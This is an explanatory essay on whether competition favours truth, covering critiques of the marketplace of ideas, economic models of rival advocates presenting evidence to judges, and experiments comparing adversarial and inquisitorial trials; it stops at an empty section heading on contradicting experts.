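Much of the argument for this view began as criticism of the marketplace of ideas. If competition alone favoured truth, truth should do better with fewer rules.

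### What competition maximises

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, give the most careful version of this criticism. The claim they examine, which they call the market-for-speech thesis, is that people will possess more truth in total if only free-market mechanisms regulate speech than if governments or private bodies impose other rules. Goldman (1999), in *Social Epistemology*, explains how to measure truth possession. If a person's confidence in a claim rises from 0.4 to 0.8, she has gained truth if the claim is true and lost it if the claim is false.

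Goldman and Cox then look at cases in which regulation seems to help, but concede that most are debatable. Their main argument comes from economic theory. Economists can prove that a perfectly competitive market is efficient, in the sense that no change could benefit one person without harming another. The proof takes people's preferences as given and doesn't require them to prefer truth.

For example, suppose a reader would pay $3 for a careful report on a new drug and $1 for a rumour about it. The report would cost $5 to produce for her, and the rumour costs ten cents. A competitive market will sell her the rumour. This is efficient, because the report costs more than it is worth to her, but she may well end up believing something false. If careful reporting were cheaper, or if she cared more about being right, the same market would sell her the report. The law professor C. Edwin Baker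 adds in *Two Misplaced Objections* that what markets supply depends on what it costs and what people can pay, as well as on what they want.

Another mismatch, which Herzog (2023) points out in *Citizen Knowledge*, is that markets are good at giving different people different things, but the truth is the same for everyone. Someone who likes tea loses nothing when her neighbour buys coffee. But if rival websites sell each group a different account of the same event, every customer may be satisfied even though most of them are wrong.

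Real markets in speech are also far from perfect. Someone who buys an apple can taste it, but someone who buys a news story may not know whether it is true even after reading it. Goldman and Cox cite the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones will pay only for average quality. Suppose readers would pay $3 for a careful newspaper and $1 for a careless one, and half of the papers are careful. Readers who can't tell which is which will pay $2. A careful paper that costs $2.20 a copy to produce then has to close. Once all the careful ones have closed, the price falls to $1, and a careless paper that costs 50 cents to produce still makes a profit. *Economic Perspectives on Free Speech* likewise predicts that bad speech will tend to drive out good. The prediction is weaker where readers eventually find out which papers misled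 them, since a careful paper can then charge for its reputation.

Under different rules, self-interest can bring the truth out. A dealer whose car got top marks from an inspector will show buyers the report, because otherwise they will assume the car is average. The dealer with the second-best car then has the same reason to show hers, and so on, until only the dealer with the worst car stays silent and buyers can infer that her car is the worst. Economists call this unravelling. It works even if the dealers are dishonest, as long as they can't get away with forging the report. Goldman and Cox note that it happens only if buyers can verify the information and someone punishes lying, and they doubt that these conditions are common.

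### How a trial differs from a market

Goldman and Cox end by comparing a free market in speech with an adversarial system. They draw partly on a 1986 model by the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in which rival interested parties supply the facts to a decision-maker.

In a market, how often people hear a speaker depends partly on what she can spend. A trial guarantees each side a hearing, and the jurors have to sit through both. Goldman and Cox observe that the open market for ideas has no equivalent of a jury, a group that the system itself selects to judge. A trial also restricts speech to get at the truth. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may keep relevant evidence from the jury if the danger that it will mislead or prejudice them substantially outweighs its value as proof. Anyone who believes that more speech always helps would have to consider that rule a mistake.

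They don't idealise trials, however. Parties hire their own lawyers, so richer parties can still buy more skill and time. Poor jury selection can skew verdicts, and weak disclosure rules can leave crucial evidence undiscovered. Jurors may also vote for a verdict they don't believe, for instance to send a message, so a count of correct verdicts would not show how many true beliefs trials had produced.

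### Two models of the news

In 2008 the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro argued that competition among news outlets tends to remove bias when it comes from the suppliers, as when an owner or a government wants to keep a story out of the papers.

Imagine a mayor who would pay up to $350,000 to hide a scandal. A newspaper that broke the story alone would earn $100,000 from it. If the town has one paper, he can buy its silence for $100,000. If it has four independent papers, he has to pay each of them that much, because any of them could earn it by publishing alone. The total is $400,000, more than he will pay, so the story comes out even if every editor is willing to take a bribe. But if one company buys all four papers, he needs to pay only $100,000 again. Competition had a similar effect in 2004, when the American broadcaster CBS held back its report on the abuse of prisoners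 at Abu Ghraib for two weeks at the Pentagon's request, then broadcast it when other journalists were about to publish.

Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer had modelled the opposite case in 2005. Their readers dislike slanted stories, but they also dislike stories that contradict what they already believe. Suppose the best evidence shows that a policy created 2,000 jobs, while readers believe it created 6,000. If a reader's annoyance is the square of the slant plus the square of the gap between the story and her belief, both in thousands of jobs, an accurate story scores 0 + 16 = 16. A story that gives the figure as 4,000 scores 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest possible. In general, if readers give weight χ to slant and φ to contradiction, the story that annoys them least lies a fraction φ/(χ + φ) of the way from the evidence to their belief.

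A newspaper that prints the accurate figure will therefore lose its readers to one that prints 4,000, and any new paper will print 4,000 too. Competition lowers the papers' prices but does not make them more accurate.

When readers disagree with each other, competition can even make reporting less accurate. Suppose half of them believe that the policy created 6,000 jobs and the other half that it destroyed 2,000. A single newspaper that has to please both groups does best by printing the accurate figure of 2,000 jobs created. Two rival newspapers can take one group each, and will print 4,000 and zero. In the full model their figures are even further apart, because newspapers that differ more compete less on price. Mullainathan and Shleifer thought that a conscientious reader could get closer to the truth by reading both. The average of the two figures is exactly right here, but only because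 the two groups are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions.

The two models are compatible, since one is about what suppliers want to hide and the other is about what readers want to hear. Williams collected evidence that the slant of American newspapers follows their readers' politics more closely than their owners', which suggests that the second model fits the United States better. The first probably fits a country where the government can pressure a few large publishers.

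### Changing a rule and measuring the effect

If the rules decide the result, changing a rule should change it. In *Testing the Marketplace of Ideas* (2015), Ho and Schauer review the social science and find at best mixed support for the idea that a claim's truth does much to explain whether people accept it. They then study laws that restrict speech in buffer zones around polling places and abortion clinics.

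To study polling places, Ho and Schauer used data on more than 1.3 million voters in San Francisco and Hudson County, New Jersey, and compared people on either side of a zone's boundary, who should otherwise be much alike. They found suggestive evidence that the zones in Hudson County reduced turnout, perhaps because campaigners remind passers-by that there is an election. To study clinics, they compared states over time. The data were limited, but the abortion rate in Massachusetts, if anything, fell after the state restricted protest. They suggest the restriction may have pushed protesters towards more persuasive kinds of speech.

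The study suggests that a modest rule about where people may speak can have unintended effects. Despite its title, it does not test whether truth wins, because turnout and abortion rates are not true or false beliefs.

A court usually gets its forensic evidence from a single laboratory, whose staff know that prosecutors would like them to report a match. Goldman (2009), in *Social Epistemology*, describes an experiment in which the economist Roger Koppl and his colleagues imitated this situation with a game where senders report to a receiver. When three senders reported instead of one, the systematic error rate fell by two thirds. Goldman adds that real laboratories might have to work without knowing one another's results, so that they could not collude.

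The participants were playing a game rather than running real laboratories, but the result shows that changing the number of speakers can greatly increase accuracy. Three laboratories that honestly test the same sample will usually agree without arranging it, whereas laboratories that invent their results have to coordinate. The rule therefore probably works by exposing an advantage that the truth already had. If so, people who say that the rules decide are right about what to change, but the change helps because of the advantage claimed by people who say that truth wins.

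### Being right for the right reasons

Blocher (2019), in *Free Speech and Justified True Belief*, accepts much of the criticism of the marketplace of ideas. He suggests that free speech should serve knowledge, defined roughly as justified true belief, rather than true belief alone. The law already distinguishes the two. If a prosecutor lies to convict a guilty man, the jury's belief in his guilt is true, but the conviction might not stand. Blocher concedes that courtroom rules can't simply be applied to public discussion, and he does not want to limit protection to opinions backed by good reasons.

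On this account, a contest can succeed even when the wrong side wins, if the audience weighed good evidence sensibly. That makes the defence of free speech less vulnerable to examples of popular falsehoods. But it still matters whether truth has an advantage, because there would be little point in preferring good reasons if they did not lead to true beliefs more often than bad ones. Blocher also observes that people now disagree most deeply about which sources and institutions are reliable. Anyone who wants rules that reward good reasons will have to settle that disagreement first, or give someone the power to settle it.

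### Who sets the rules

Whoever writes the rules may want one side to win. Goldman and Cox acknowledge that the state is not always disinterested and may not be competent to judge what is true, though they add that this doesn't mean regulation never helps. *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, goes further, arguing that government failure is worse than market failure in dealing with misinformation on social media.

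Well-meant rules can do harm. British libel law required a newspaper to prove that what it printed was true. The European edition of the Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia was monitoring the bank accounts of prominent businesses in case terrorists were using them, and one of the businesses sued. The paper could not prove in open court that a secretive government was secretly monitoring accounts. Britain's highest court sided with the paper in 2006 because the article was in the public interest. Goldman thinks the old rule, which presumably existed to stop false stories, had also been stopping true ones, and that the change probably helped the public learn more truths.

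The economist Ronald Coase noticed in a 1974 essay that many people who favour regulating goods oppose regulating ideas. *Ronald Coase*, a summary from the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, stresses that this is inconsistent, because people cite buyers' poor information as a reason to regulate goods, yet political speech is full of deception and its audience is often ignorant. Someone persuaded by this could conclude either that governments should regulate goods less or that they should regulate ideas more.

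Governments already punish some false speech to keep markets working. Thomas Joo, a law professor, argues in *The Worst Test of Truth* that economic markets do not produce truth by themselves, and that fraud and securities laws are based on that premise. In 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he had secured the funding to buy out Tesla's public shareholders. The US securities regulator sued him for misleading investors, and he and the company settled for $20 million each. No comparable regulator polices what politicians tell voters, and many people would be alarmed by one.

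Doing without rules isn't possible either. An essay in Boston Review argues that the existing marketplace of ideas is itself a system of regulation, since property law determines who owns a television station and therefore who may speak on it. When the US Supreme Court upheld a rule in 1969 requiring broadcasters to give airtime to people they had attacked, it described the First Amendment's purpose as preserving an uninhibited marketplace of ideas. Herzog concludes that the metaphor can't be used to decide which speech to regulate. She recommends basing the rules for each setting on the purpose of the discussion. A scientific journal needs referees, and Wikipedia requires its editors to cite published sources, but neither rule would suit a conversation in a pub.

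### A tendency can survive exceptions

Defenders of the marketplace can also reply that they claim only that truth usually wins. Frederick Schauer notes in *Facts and the First Amendment* that this has been the usual form of the claim since Milton. Examples of successful lies don't refute it, just as healthy old smokers don't refute the claim that smoking causes cancer. But doctors have compared large numbers of smokers with non-smokers, and Schauer finds little evidence of that kind for the claim about truth.

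This reply has little force against Goldman and Cox, because their main argument doesn't depend on examples of failure. They argue that competition has no general tendency to produce true beliefs, since it supplies whatever people are willing to pay for. The thesis they attack is that the free market does better than any regulated alternative, so a single alternative that did better would refute it. A defender could retreat to the claim that the market does better than the rules real governments would write, but whether that is true depends on the government as much as on the market.

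However, Goldman and Cox refute only the market explanation of why truth might win. Aristotle thought that true claims are easier to prove. If he was right, truth could have an advantage in any contest where the audience wants to know the answer and can follow the proof, whoever sets the rules.

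## Whether rival advocates bring out the facts: the economic models

Economists have built models to find out when a judge who depends on two rival advocates for the facts learns enough to decide correctly. In these models, the judge wants the right answer and can follow a proof, but each advocate shows her only the facts that help their side.

A small example helps explain several of these models. Five facts bear on a claim for damages, three favouring the plaintiff and two the defendant. The judge is naive. She awards the plaintiff a percentage of the money that matches the percentage of facts in the plaintiff's favour, counting only the facts she sees and not asking what anyone left out. If she saw all five, she would award 60%, which we can treat as the right answer.

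### When both sides know everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied parties who can hide facts but can't invent them. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, gives the example of a seller who truthfully says his product meets one standard but doesn't mention a stricter one that it fails.

Suppose three of five facts favor the plaintiff and two favor the defendant, and the judge doesn't realize that each party shows only the facts that help it. If only the plaintiff knows the facts, he shows his three and the judge awards him everything. If the defendant knows them too, she shows her two and the award falls to 60%, which is what the judge would have awarded with full information.

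A shrewder judge may not need the defendant. If she knows that there are five facts and that the plaintiff knows them all, and he shows her only three, she can infer that the other two hurt his case, just as car buyers distrust a dealer who withholds an inspection report. Milgrom and Roberts found that a less shrewd judge can rely on competition between the parties instead if their interests are sufficiently opposed, or if she is trying to serve their welfare. In other settings she needs both competing parties and scepticism.

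Two sides' interests are not opposed enough to bring out a fact that hurts both. Suppose two firms are fighting over a payment under a contract that was part of an illegal price-fixing scheme. Both know this, and neither will mention it, however bitter the dispute. A customer who paid the inflated price might reveal it, but isn't in the courtroom.

The result also depends on both sides knowing every fact. Suppose the plaintiff finds each of his facts 90% of the time and the defendant finds each of hers 50% of the time. On average he shows 2.7 facts and she shows 1.0, which gives him about 73% of the total. If the rates are reversed, the averages are 1.5 and 1.8, and the defendant gets more than half the money despite having the weaker case.

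Equal searching doesn't make every verdict right either. If each side finds half of its facts on average, the plaintiff shows 1.5 and the defendant 1.0, which gives the plaintiff the correct 60%. But the plaintiff shows more facts than the defendant in only half of such trials, and fewer in 19%.

A judge who knew how well each side searched could correct for it by dividing 2.7 by 0.9 and 1.0 by 0.5, which gives three facts against two. But competition was supposed to make that kind of sophistication unnecessary.

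### Evidence that costs money

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, let the parties decide how much evidence to pay for. Evidence in their model resembles flips of a weighted coin, where heads favour the plaintiff and tails the defendant. The award the plaintiff deserves equals the coin's chance of landing heads, for example 60%. Each side knows how the coin is weighted, pays for its own flips, and shows the jury only the results that help it. The jury wrongly treats what it sees as a random sample.

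Even so, the jury gets the right answer, because heads are cheaper to find than tails. The plaintiff needs about 1.7 flips for each head, while the defendant needs 2.5 for each tail. Each side stops when another favourable result would cost more than it would gain. In a simplified version, suppose that the jury has seen *h* heads and *t* tails, the stake is *S*, each flip costs *c*, and the coin lands heads with probability *p*. Then the two sides stop when

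- *St*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/*p* for the plaintiff, and
- *Sh*/(*h* + *t*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*) for the defendant.

The left side of each equation is the value of one more favourable result, and the right side is its cost. Dividing one equation by the other gives *t*/*h* = (1 − *p*)/*p*, so the share of heads is exactly *p*. If *p* is 0.6, $100,000 is at stake and each flip costs $100, the plaintiff shows 144 heads, the defendant shows 96 tails, and the jury awards 60%.

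Froeb and Kobayashi found that the result also holds when the jury starts out biased. Suppose the jurors lean towards the defendant as if they had already seen 40 tails. She then stops after showing 56 tails of her own, and the award is still 60%.

This works only if both sides produce evidence. If the jurors start as if they had seen 200 tails, the defendant has no reason to show any tails. The plaintiff has reason to show only about 146 heads, and the award is 42%.

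The kind of bias matters too. Botelho describes a 2000 reply by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino, who considered jurors whose bias affects how they weigh each piece of evidence. If jurors give every head half its proper weight, the award in the coin example drops to 43%. Showing more heads doesn't correct this, because the jurors discount those as well. Farmer and Pecorino concluded that competing advocates can sometimes make a jury's initial bias worse.

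The other crucial assumption is that a flip costs both sides the same. If the defendant pays twice as much per flip, perhaps because the records are in the plaintiff's offices, the award rises from 60% to 75%. In general, doubling one side's costs doubles the other side's odds.

In *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999), Richard Posner, then chief judge of a US federal appeals court, nevertheless argued that the party with the objectively stronger case can generally obtain favourable evidence more cheaply. This is similar to Aristotle's claim that the truth is easier to prove. But the advantage can be small. In the coin example, it disappears if the plaintiff's flips cost one and a half times as much as the defendant's, and the jury then awards 50%.

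### Why pay partisans to search?

A court could avoid these distortions by sending one neutral investigator to look for evidence on both sides. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) explains why it may be hard to get the investigator to do so.

Suppose searching for evidence on one side costs an investigator $1,000 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. If evidence turns up for only one side, the court decides for that side. If it turns up for both or neither, the court leaves things as they are. The court can't observe how hard anyone searched, so it can pay only according to the decision. Paying the investigator when nothing changes would reward him for doing nothing, so the court pays him only when it decides for one side.

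An investigator who searches for evidence on one side gets his fee 40% of the time. If he searches both sides, he gets it only 48% of the time, because evidence for one side cancels evidence for the other. The second search costs him $1,000 and raises his chance of payment by 8 percentage points, so the fee would have to be at least $12,500 to make it worthwhile. At that fee, he would earn $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, searching the second side would reduce his chance of payment from 60% to 48%, and no fee would persuade him to do it.

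Two advocates don't have this problem, because neither has to undermine their own findings. Each gets a fee only if their side wins, and each side wins 24% of the time when both search. A fee of about $4,200 is enough to cover each advocate's effort, and the court pays $2,000 on average for the same two searches.

A lone investigator who finds evidence for both sides is also tempted to hide the evidence for one side, because he can earn his fee that way. Advocates also hide evidence that hurts their case, but their opponents are looking for it.

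This argument assumes that the court can't pay for the evidence itself. *Partisan Advocates* relaxes that assumption and concludes that partisans are still cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

It is harder to say how much a salaried official will do out of conscience or ambition. Posner doubts that a judge who does the investigating has much reason to work hard, because no one can easily tell whether he found the facts correctly. John Langbein, a legal scholar who admires German procedure, replied that the state can design judges' careers to reward diligence. Posner thinks this may not be feasible in American political culture. Neither answer comes from the model, which leaves out professional pride.

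### What silence reveals

Sometimes neither side proves anything, and the judge still has to decide. Suppose a plaintiff's claim is as likely to be true as false, and nobody can prove a falsehood. If the claim is true, the plaintiff can prove it 90% of the time. If it is false, the defendant can prove it false only 50% of the time.

When neither side offers proof, the claim is false five times out of six, because a plaintiff with a true claim could probably have proved it. A judge who rules for the defendant in these cases is wrong in only 5% of all trials, compared with 15% if she tossed a coin instead.

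Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, used inferences of this kind to compare an arbitrator who hears the two parties with one who investigates for himself. The adversarial procedure was strictly better, even when the investigating arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties.

In the example, the equivalent is an arbitrator who finds the proof 70% of the time, whichever side is right, and makes a mistake in 15% of cases. His failure to find proof doesn't indicate who is right, but a well-placed plaintiff's failure to produce it is strong evidence against the plaintiff. The judge gets this benefit by putting the burden of proof on the party who is more likely to have the evidence.

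The judge has to know which party has better access to proof. If both sides could find proof 70% of the time, she would learn nothing from their silence and would do no better than the arbitrator. If she wrongly believed that the defendant had better access, and ruled for the plaintiff whenever neither side had proof, she would be wrong in 25% of trials.

Jurors who don't know the rules of evidence can also misread silence. If a judge has excluded a document, a juror may wonder why the plaintiff never produced it and hold its absence against him. Posner therefore suggests explaining the basic rules to jurors.

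In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) found that neither an adversarial nor an inquisitorial court is always better, so Shin's result doesn't settle the general comparison. They weighed the parties' better information against an ideal investigator's neutrality. Their adversarial court bases its estimate on the difference between the most favourable pieces of evidence each side produces, and their inquisitorial court uses the average of a sample.

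### Whether more persuaders help

Matthew Gentzkow, whose work on competing newspapers the previous section described, and Emir Kamenica showed in 2017 that, under certain conditions, competition between persuaders can't reduce the information that reaches an audience. The persuaders in their model choose which tests to run but can't lie about the results.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's best-known example, from 2011, has a single prosecutor. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A perfect test would give him 30 convictions, so he instead chooses a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent ones. Each flagged person is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, even though she knows only 30 of the 100 are guilty.

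If a defence lawyer can run further tests on the same people, she could use one that identifies one of the 60 as certainly guilty, without clearing any of the innocent. That leaves 29 guilty people among the other 59, which is just under 50%, so the judge acquits all 59. The prosecutor can then respond with a test that clears a few of the innocent, so that at least half of the rest are guilty and the judge convicts them. One side or the other can always gain from another test until the judge knows exactly who is guilty.

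Together the two lawyers tell the judge everything, even though neither is trying to inform her. This depends on each side being able to add to whatever the other has revealed. If the defence lawyer can't afford a test or can't get access to the samples, the judge still convicts 60 people.

Competition may also have to be strong before it has this effect. Au and Whitmeyer (2018), in *Attraction versus Persuasion*, modelled firms that compete by advertising how much a shopper will learn about their products from a visit. When competition is strong enough, or the products are good enough on average, the firms provide full information. Otherwise they vary how much they provide, and shoppers learn less.

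The judges and shoppers in these models all want the right answer, unlike the newspaper readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's.

### Exaggeration and disputed interpretations

In the models so far, nobody could fabricate evidence. Emons and Fluet (2009), in *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, let the parties exaggerate, but at a cost that rises steeply with the size of the exaggeration. They point out, for example, that expert witnesses charge more the more they distort the truth.

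Suppose the judge expects damages of about $100,000, testifying costs $10,000, and exaggerating by $10,000 costs another $5,000, with the cost of exaggeration quadrupling each time the exaggeration doubles. Both parties know the true figure. If it is between $90,000 and $110,000, neither testifies and the judge awards $100,000. If it is $130,000, the plaintiff testifies, claims about $139,500, and spends about $4,500 on the exaggeration. The judge expects this exaggeration, deduces the true figure from the claim, and awards $130,000.

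So the judge gets the right answer and the plaintiff gains nothing from lying, but he would lose money by being honest. If he claimed exactly $130,000, the judge would assume he was exaggerating as usual and award only about $121,000.

The defendant stays silent because the judge can work out the truth once the plaintiff has testified, and paying to contradict him wouldn't change her mind. She relies on knowing what it costs to lie, not on an opponent to expose the lie. If fabrication cost nothing, or if she didn't know the cost, she couldn't correct for it. The model may fit an exaggeration that ruins an honest-looking expert's reputation, but it doesn't fit a forged email that takes a minute to write.

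Emons and Fluet compared this procedure with one in which the judge decides in advance whether to hear nobody, one party or both. If the judge cares very little about accuracy, she does better by controlling the testimony, because she can refuse to hear anyone. She also does better by controlling it if she cares a great deal about accuracy, because she can insist on hearing a party even when the sum is close to what she expected. Leaving the choice to the parties can be better when her concern for accuracy is between these extremes.

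Both sides may also accept all the evidence and disagree about what it means. In an antitrust trial, for example, each side may hire an economist to predict what a merger will do to prices. *Adversarial decision-making* (Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz, 2016) models a court that must choose between two such interpretations. If the court can always tell which one fits the evidence better, both sides offer the best-fitting interpretation, because a rival could beat any other with one that fits slightly better.

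If the court sometimes gets this wrong, each side has a reason to exaggerate, since it gains more by winning with an extreme interpretation. In the model, λ measures how well the court can tell the two interpretations apart. When one interpretation fits the evidence three times as well as the other, the court chooses it half the time if λ is 0, 75% of the time if λ is 1, and 90% if λ is 2. Froeb and colleagues found that the court's decisions are biased towards the party with the less likely and more extreme interpretation. The bias disappears as the court becomes more discerning or the evidence accumulates.

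This seriously limits the optimistic results. Competition between experts works best when the judge can already tell good analysis from bad, but a court usually needs experts because it can't make that distinction itself.

### Paying for the contest

The formula for the imperfect court is equivalent to one that the economist Gordon Tullock developed for contests in which people spend money to win a prize. Tullock was also a prominent critic of adversarial trials. In Emons and Fluet's summary, he complained that such trials duplicate effort unnecessarily and produce too much misleading information at great expense.

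The waste can be large. In the coin example, the plaintiff has to flip 240 times to get his 144 heads, and the defendant has to flip 240 times to get her 96 tails. Together they spend $48,000 on a dispute over $100,000. A neutral investigator could flip the coin 60 times for $6,000 and would usually get within about six percentage points of the right answer.

Posner considers a simpler case in which one party can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by spending some amount on another piece of evidence, and the other party can cancel the gain by spending the same. If both do so, each has spent the money and their chances are unchanged. Posner calls the example somewhat unrealistic, because a party that can foresee the response has no reason to introduce the evidence, and both would gain by agreeing to leave it out. American courts normally enforce such agreements, which are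 common.

The reply works where both sides can see that their evidence will cancel out. Disputes presumably reach court because each side thinks its own evidence is stronger, and in those cases the reply works less well. The parties can also agree to keep out a fact that embarrasses them both, so a rule that allows such agreements can save money but make the verdict less accurate.

Posner's better argument is that rival lawyers, though they duplicate each other's work, try harder than an official would to support their own case and find flaws in the other side's. They do most when the stakes are high and the case is close, which is roughly when accuracy matters most. The judge can limit the expense by restricting the parties' demands for each other's documents, setting an early trial date or excluding evidence.

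Posner accepts that what the parties spend on a case doesn't always match what an accurate verdict is worth to society. Two companies may spend a fortune arguing about a repealed law, although the verdict will matter to hardly anyone else. In other cases the parties spend too little, because they don't take into account that an accurate verdict would also deter wrongdoing by other people. An investigating judge could in principle search exactly as much as the case deserves, but Posner calls "in principle" a "tremendous qualification", since the judge would also need a reason to do it.

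## Adversarial and inquisitorial courts put to the test

The economic models favour different procedures because they make different assumptions about what advocates know, what evidence costs and how well judges reason. Nobody can reliably count the mistakes that real courts make under each procedure, so most of the evidence comparing them comes from simulated trials, where the experimenters write the facts and know which side is right.

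### Why wrongful convictions can't rank the systems

Measuring how often a court is wrong requires knowing the truth about its cases from a better source than the trial. Damaška, in *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (1975), calls this a formidable problem. DNA tests sometimes reveal the truth years later, but only for crimes that leave a testable sample.

The number of known miscarriages of justice also depends on how hard people look for them. Suppose one country wrongly convicts 100 people a year and discovers 10 of the mistakes, while another wrongly convicts 40 and discovers 20. The second country would have twice as many known miscarriages, even though its courts wrongly convict fewer than half as many people.

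Equally accurate courts can also have different records because they try different cases. Suppose the courts in two countries convict 90% of guilty defendants and 10% of innocent ones. If prosecutors in the first country bring only strong cases, so that 95 of every 100 defendants are guilty, about 0.6% of those convicted will be innocent. If 80 of every 100 defendants in the second country are guilty, the figure will be 2.7%. Wrongful acquittals rarely come to light, so a country could improve its record just by convicting fewer people.

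Even with perfect figures, we couldn't tell which feature of a system caused its errors. Cavallini and Cirillo (2025) argue that American and continental European civil procedure really differ in what the parties do in the early stages, how each side gets documents from the other, how involved the judge is, and how the court examines witnesses. They don't think an inquisitorial method of gathering evidence separates the two. They see advantages and drawbacks for truth-finding in both systems.

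### Correcting a first impression

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that adversarial presentation protects judges from making up their minds too soon. He thought a lone investigator tends to settle on a theory early and fit later evidence to it, whereas two opposing advocates keep the judge considering both theories until the end.

In 1972 the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and their student Allan Lind compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in a simulated trial. They gave some of the participants judging the case a reason to expect guilt before they heard any evidence. Everyone then heard the same facts, either from two people representing opposite sides or from one person presenting everything. The initial bias had less effect on the verdicts of those who heard two presenters.

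This is good evidence that two presenters can be better than one, but the single presenter was a poor imitation of an inquisitorial court. In the continental trials that Damaška describes, the judge reads a file on the case beforehand, asks each witness to tell their story, and then questions them. The parties can add questions at the end. The judge in the experiment only listened. A real judge's questions might correct a first impression, or the file might create a stronger first impression than the researchers did. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

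### What partisans dig up

The same researchers then looked at how lawyers affect the evidence itself. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in a case about a tavern fight. Zemp had knocked his friend Adams to the floor and thrown something at him, and Adams had stabbed Zemp with a piece of glass. The question was whether Adams had acted in self-defence.

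The students bought facts about the fight from the experimenter, each costing more than the last, and chose which ones to pass to the judge. The researchers told half of the students to advance one party's interests and said their pay would depend partly on the verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision. They also controlled what each student found, so that 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts favoured the student's side.

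The partisans bought significantly more facts than the neutral students only when three quarters of the evidence was against them. When partisans faced each other, those with the weak case bought an average of 27.5 facts, compared with 17 for those with the strong case.

The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their own side, so about 36% of the facts that reached the judge favoured the weaker side, compared with only 25% of the facts the students found. Pairs of neutral students passed on the evidence in almost exactly the proportions they found it. The partisans' evidence was skewed because the two sides put in different amounts of effort. Students for the weaker side found 27.5 facts on average, and a quarter of these, about 7, helped their side. Students for the stronger side found 17, and three quarters of these, about 13, helped theirs. The weaker side therefore had 35% of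 the helpful facts. Froeb and Kobayashi's coin model reaches the right verdict because both sides flip equally often, but in this experiment the losing side worked harder.

Lind and colleagues regard this as protection against an unlucky sample. If the first facts found are misleadingly one-sided, the loser's extra effort makes the evidence more balanced. They acknowledge that when the evidence really favours one side by three to one, the judge will underestimate that side's case. If the true ratio is nine to one, the extra effort also makes the error worse, because the sample already understated the stronger side's case.

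Most of the facts that reached the judge still favored the side with more evidence, so a judge who picked the better-supported side would have reached the same verdict with either kind of lawyer. The distortion matters more when the judge awards damages in proportion to the evidence or needs overwhelming proof to convict. No judge decided the case, so the researchers measured the balance of the evidence, not the accuracy of verdicts.

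Their results also count against the claim that rival lawyers bring out more of the facts. Pairs of students presented between 18 and 20 different facts on average, whether both were partisan, both were neutral or one was partisan and the other neutral. The mixed pairs, which resembled a German criminal trial with a partisan defence lawyer and a more neutral prosecutor, consistently favoured the partisan's client. When the evidence was evenly balanced, 60% of what they presented to the judge favoured the client, and when 75% of the evidence favoured the client, 88% of what they presented did.

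Partisans who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own side than those who faced a neutral opponent, possibly because they were so eager to win that they mistook bad facts for good ones. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review article, suggests that this kind of error is widespread, and that arguing for one side skews how lawyers interpret the evidence and what they believe about the case. An advocate who sincerely misreads the evidence will not notice the weak points in her own case, so her opponent has to find them.

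### When one side has a secret

In the tavern case, either student could buy any kind of fact. In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker, Olga Vyborna and Libor Dusek studied disputes in which one side had something to hide. They gave the party who ought to lose, called Mr. Wrong, information that would discredit his case against his opponent, Mr. Right. In the adversarial version of the experiment, the two parties controlled all the evidence and the judge took no part until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the judge ran the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

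The researchers varied what Mr. Right knew. In the private-information condition, he had no idea what Mr. Wrong was hiding. For example, a man might sell a van without mentioning that a flood had ruined its wiring, and the buyer might know only that it keeps breaking down. In this condition the inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions.

With correlated information, Mr. Right had a clue to the secret. For example, the buyer might have found an old insurance form for water damage under the seat. In this condition, the adversarial procedure revealed more and was more accurate than the inquisitorial one.

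A plausible explanation is that a clue is most useful to the person with the strongest reason to follow it up. A buyer who has seen the insurance form can keep asking about floods, but one who hasn't is guessing, and a judge who questions both parties may guess better. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's model, in which competition brings out the truth because each side knows what the other is withholding.

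In American courts, the clue can come from discovery, the stage before trial when the parties must hand over relevant documents. The experiment suggests that adversarial procedure needs a rule like this to work well, and that it is weakest when one side holds all the records and doesn't have to share them, as when a patient sues a hospital without access to her medical notes.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) examined judges' decisions in the cases where the secret never came out. The judges did not draw the inferences from silence that the judge in Shin's model draws. Those in the adversarial version were more inclined to divide the money equally than those in the inquisitorial version. In the version of the paper published in 2004, they also found that the inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these cases, the opposite of what Shin predicted.

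Splitting the difference can lead to larger errors on average than ruling for one side. Suppose $100,000 is at stake and the plaintiff's failure to produce proof makes his claim five times as likely to be false as true. A judge who awards him $50,000 is wrong by $50,000 every time, while a judge who awards nothing is wrong by $100,000 in one case out of six, or about $16,700 on average.

Shin's argument also depends on the parties being unable to lie. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) extends his comparison to parties who can misrepresent the facts, and shows that the inquisitorial procedure can then give the judge more information.

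### Experts who contradict each other

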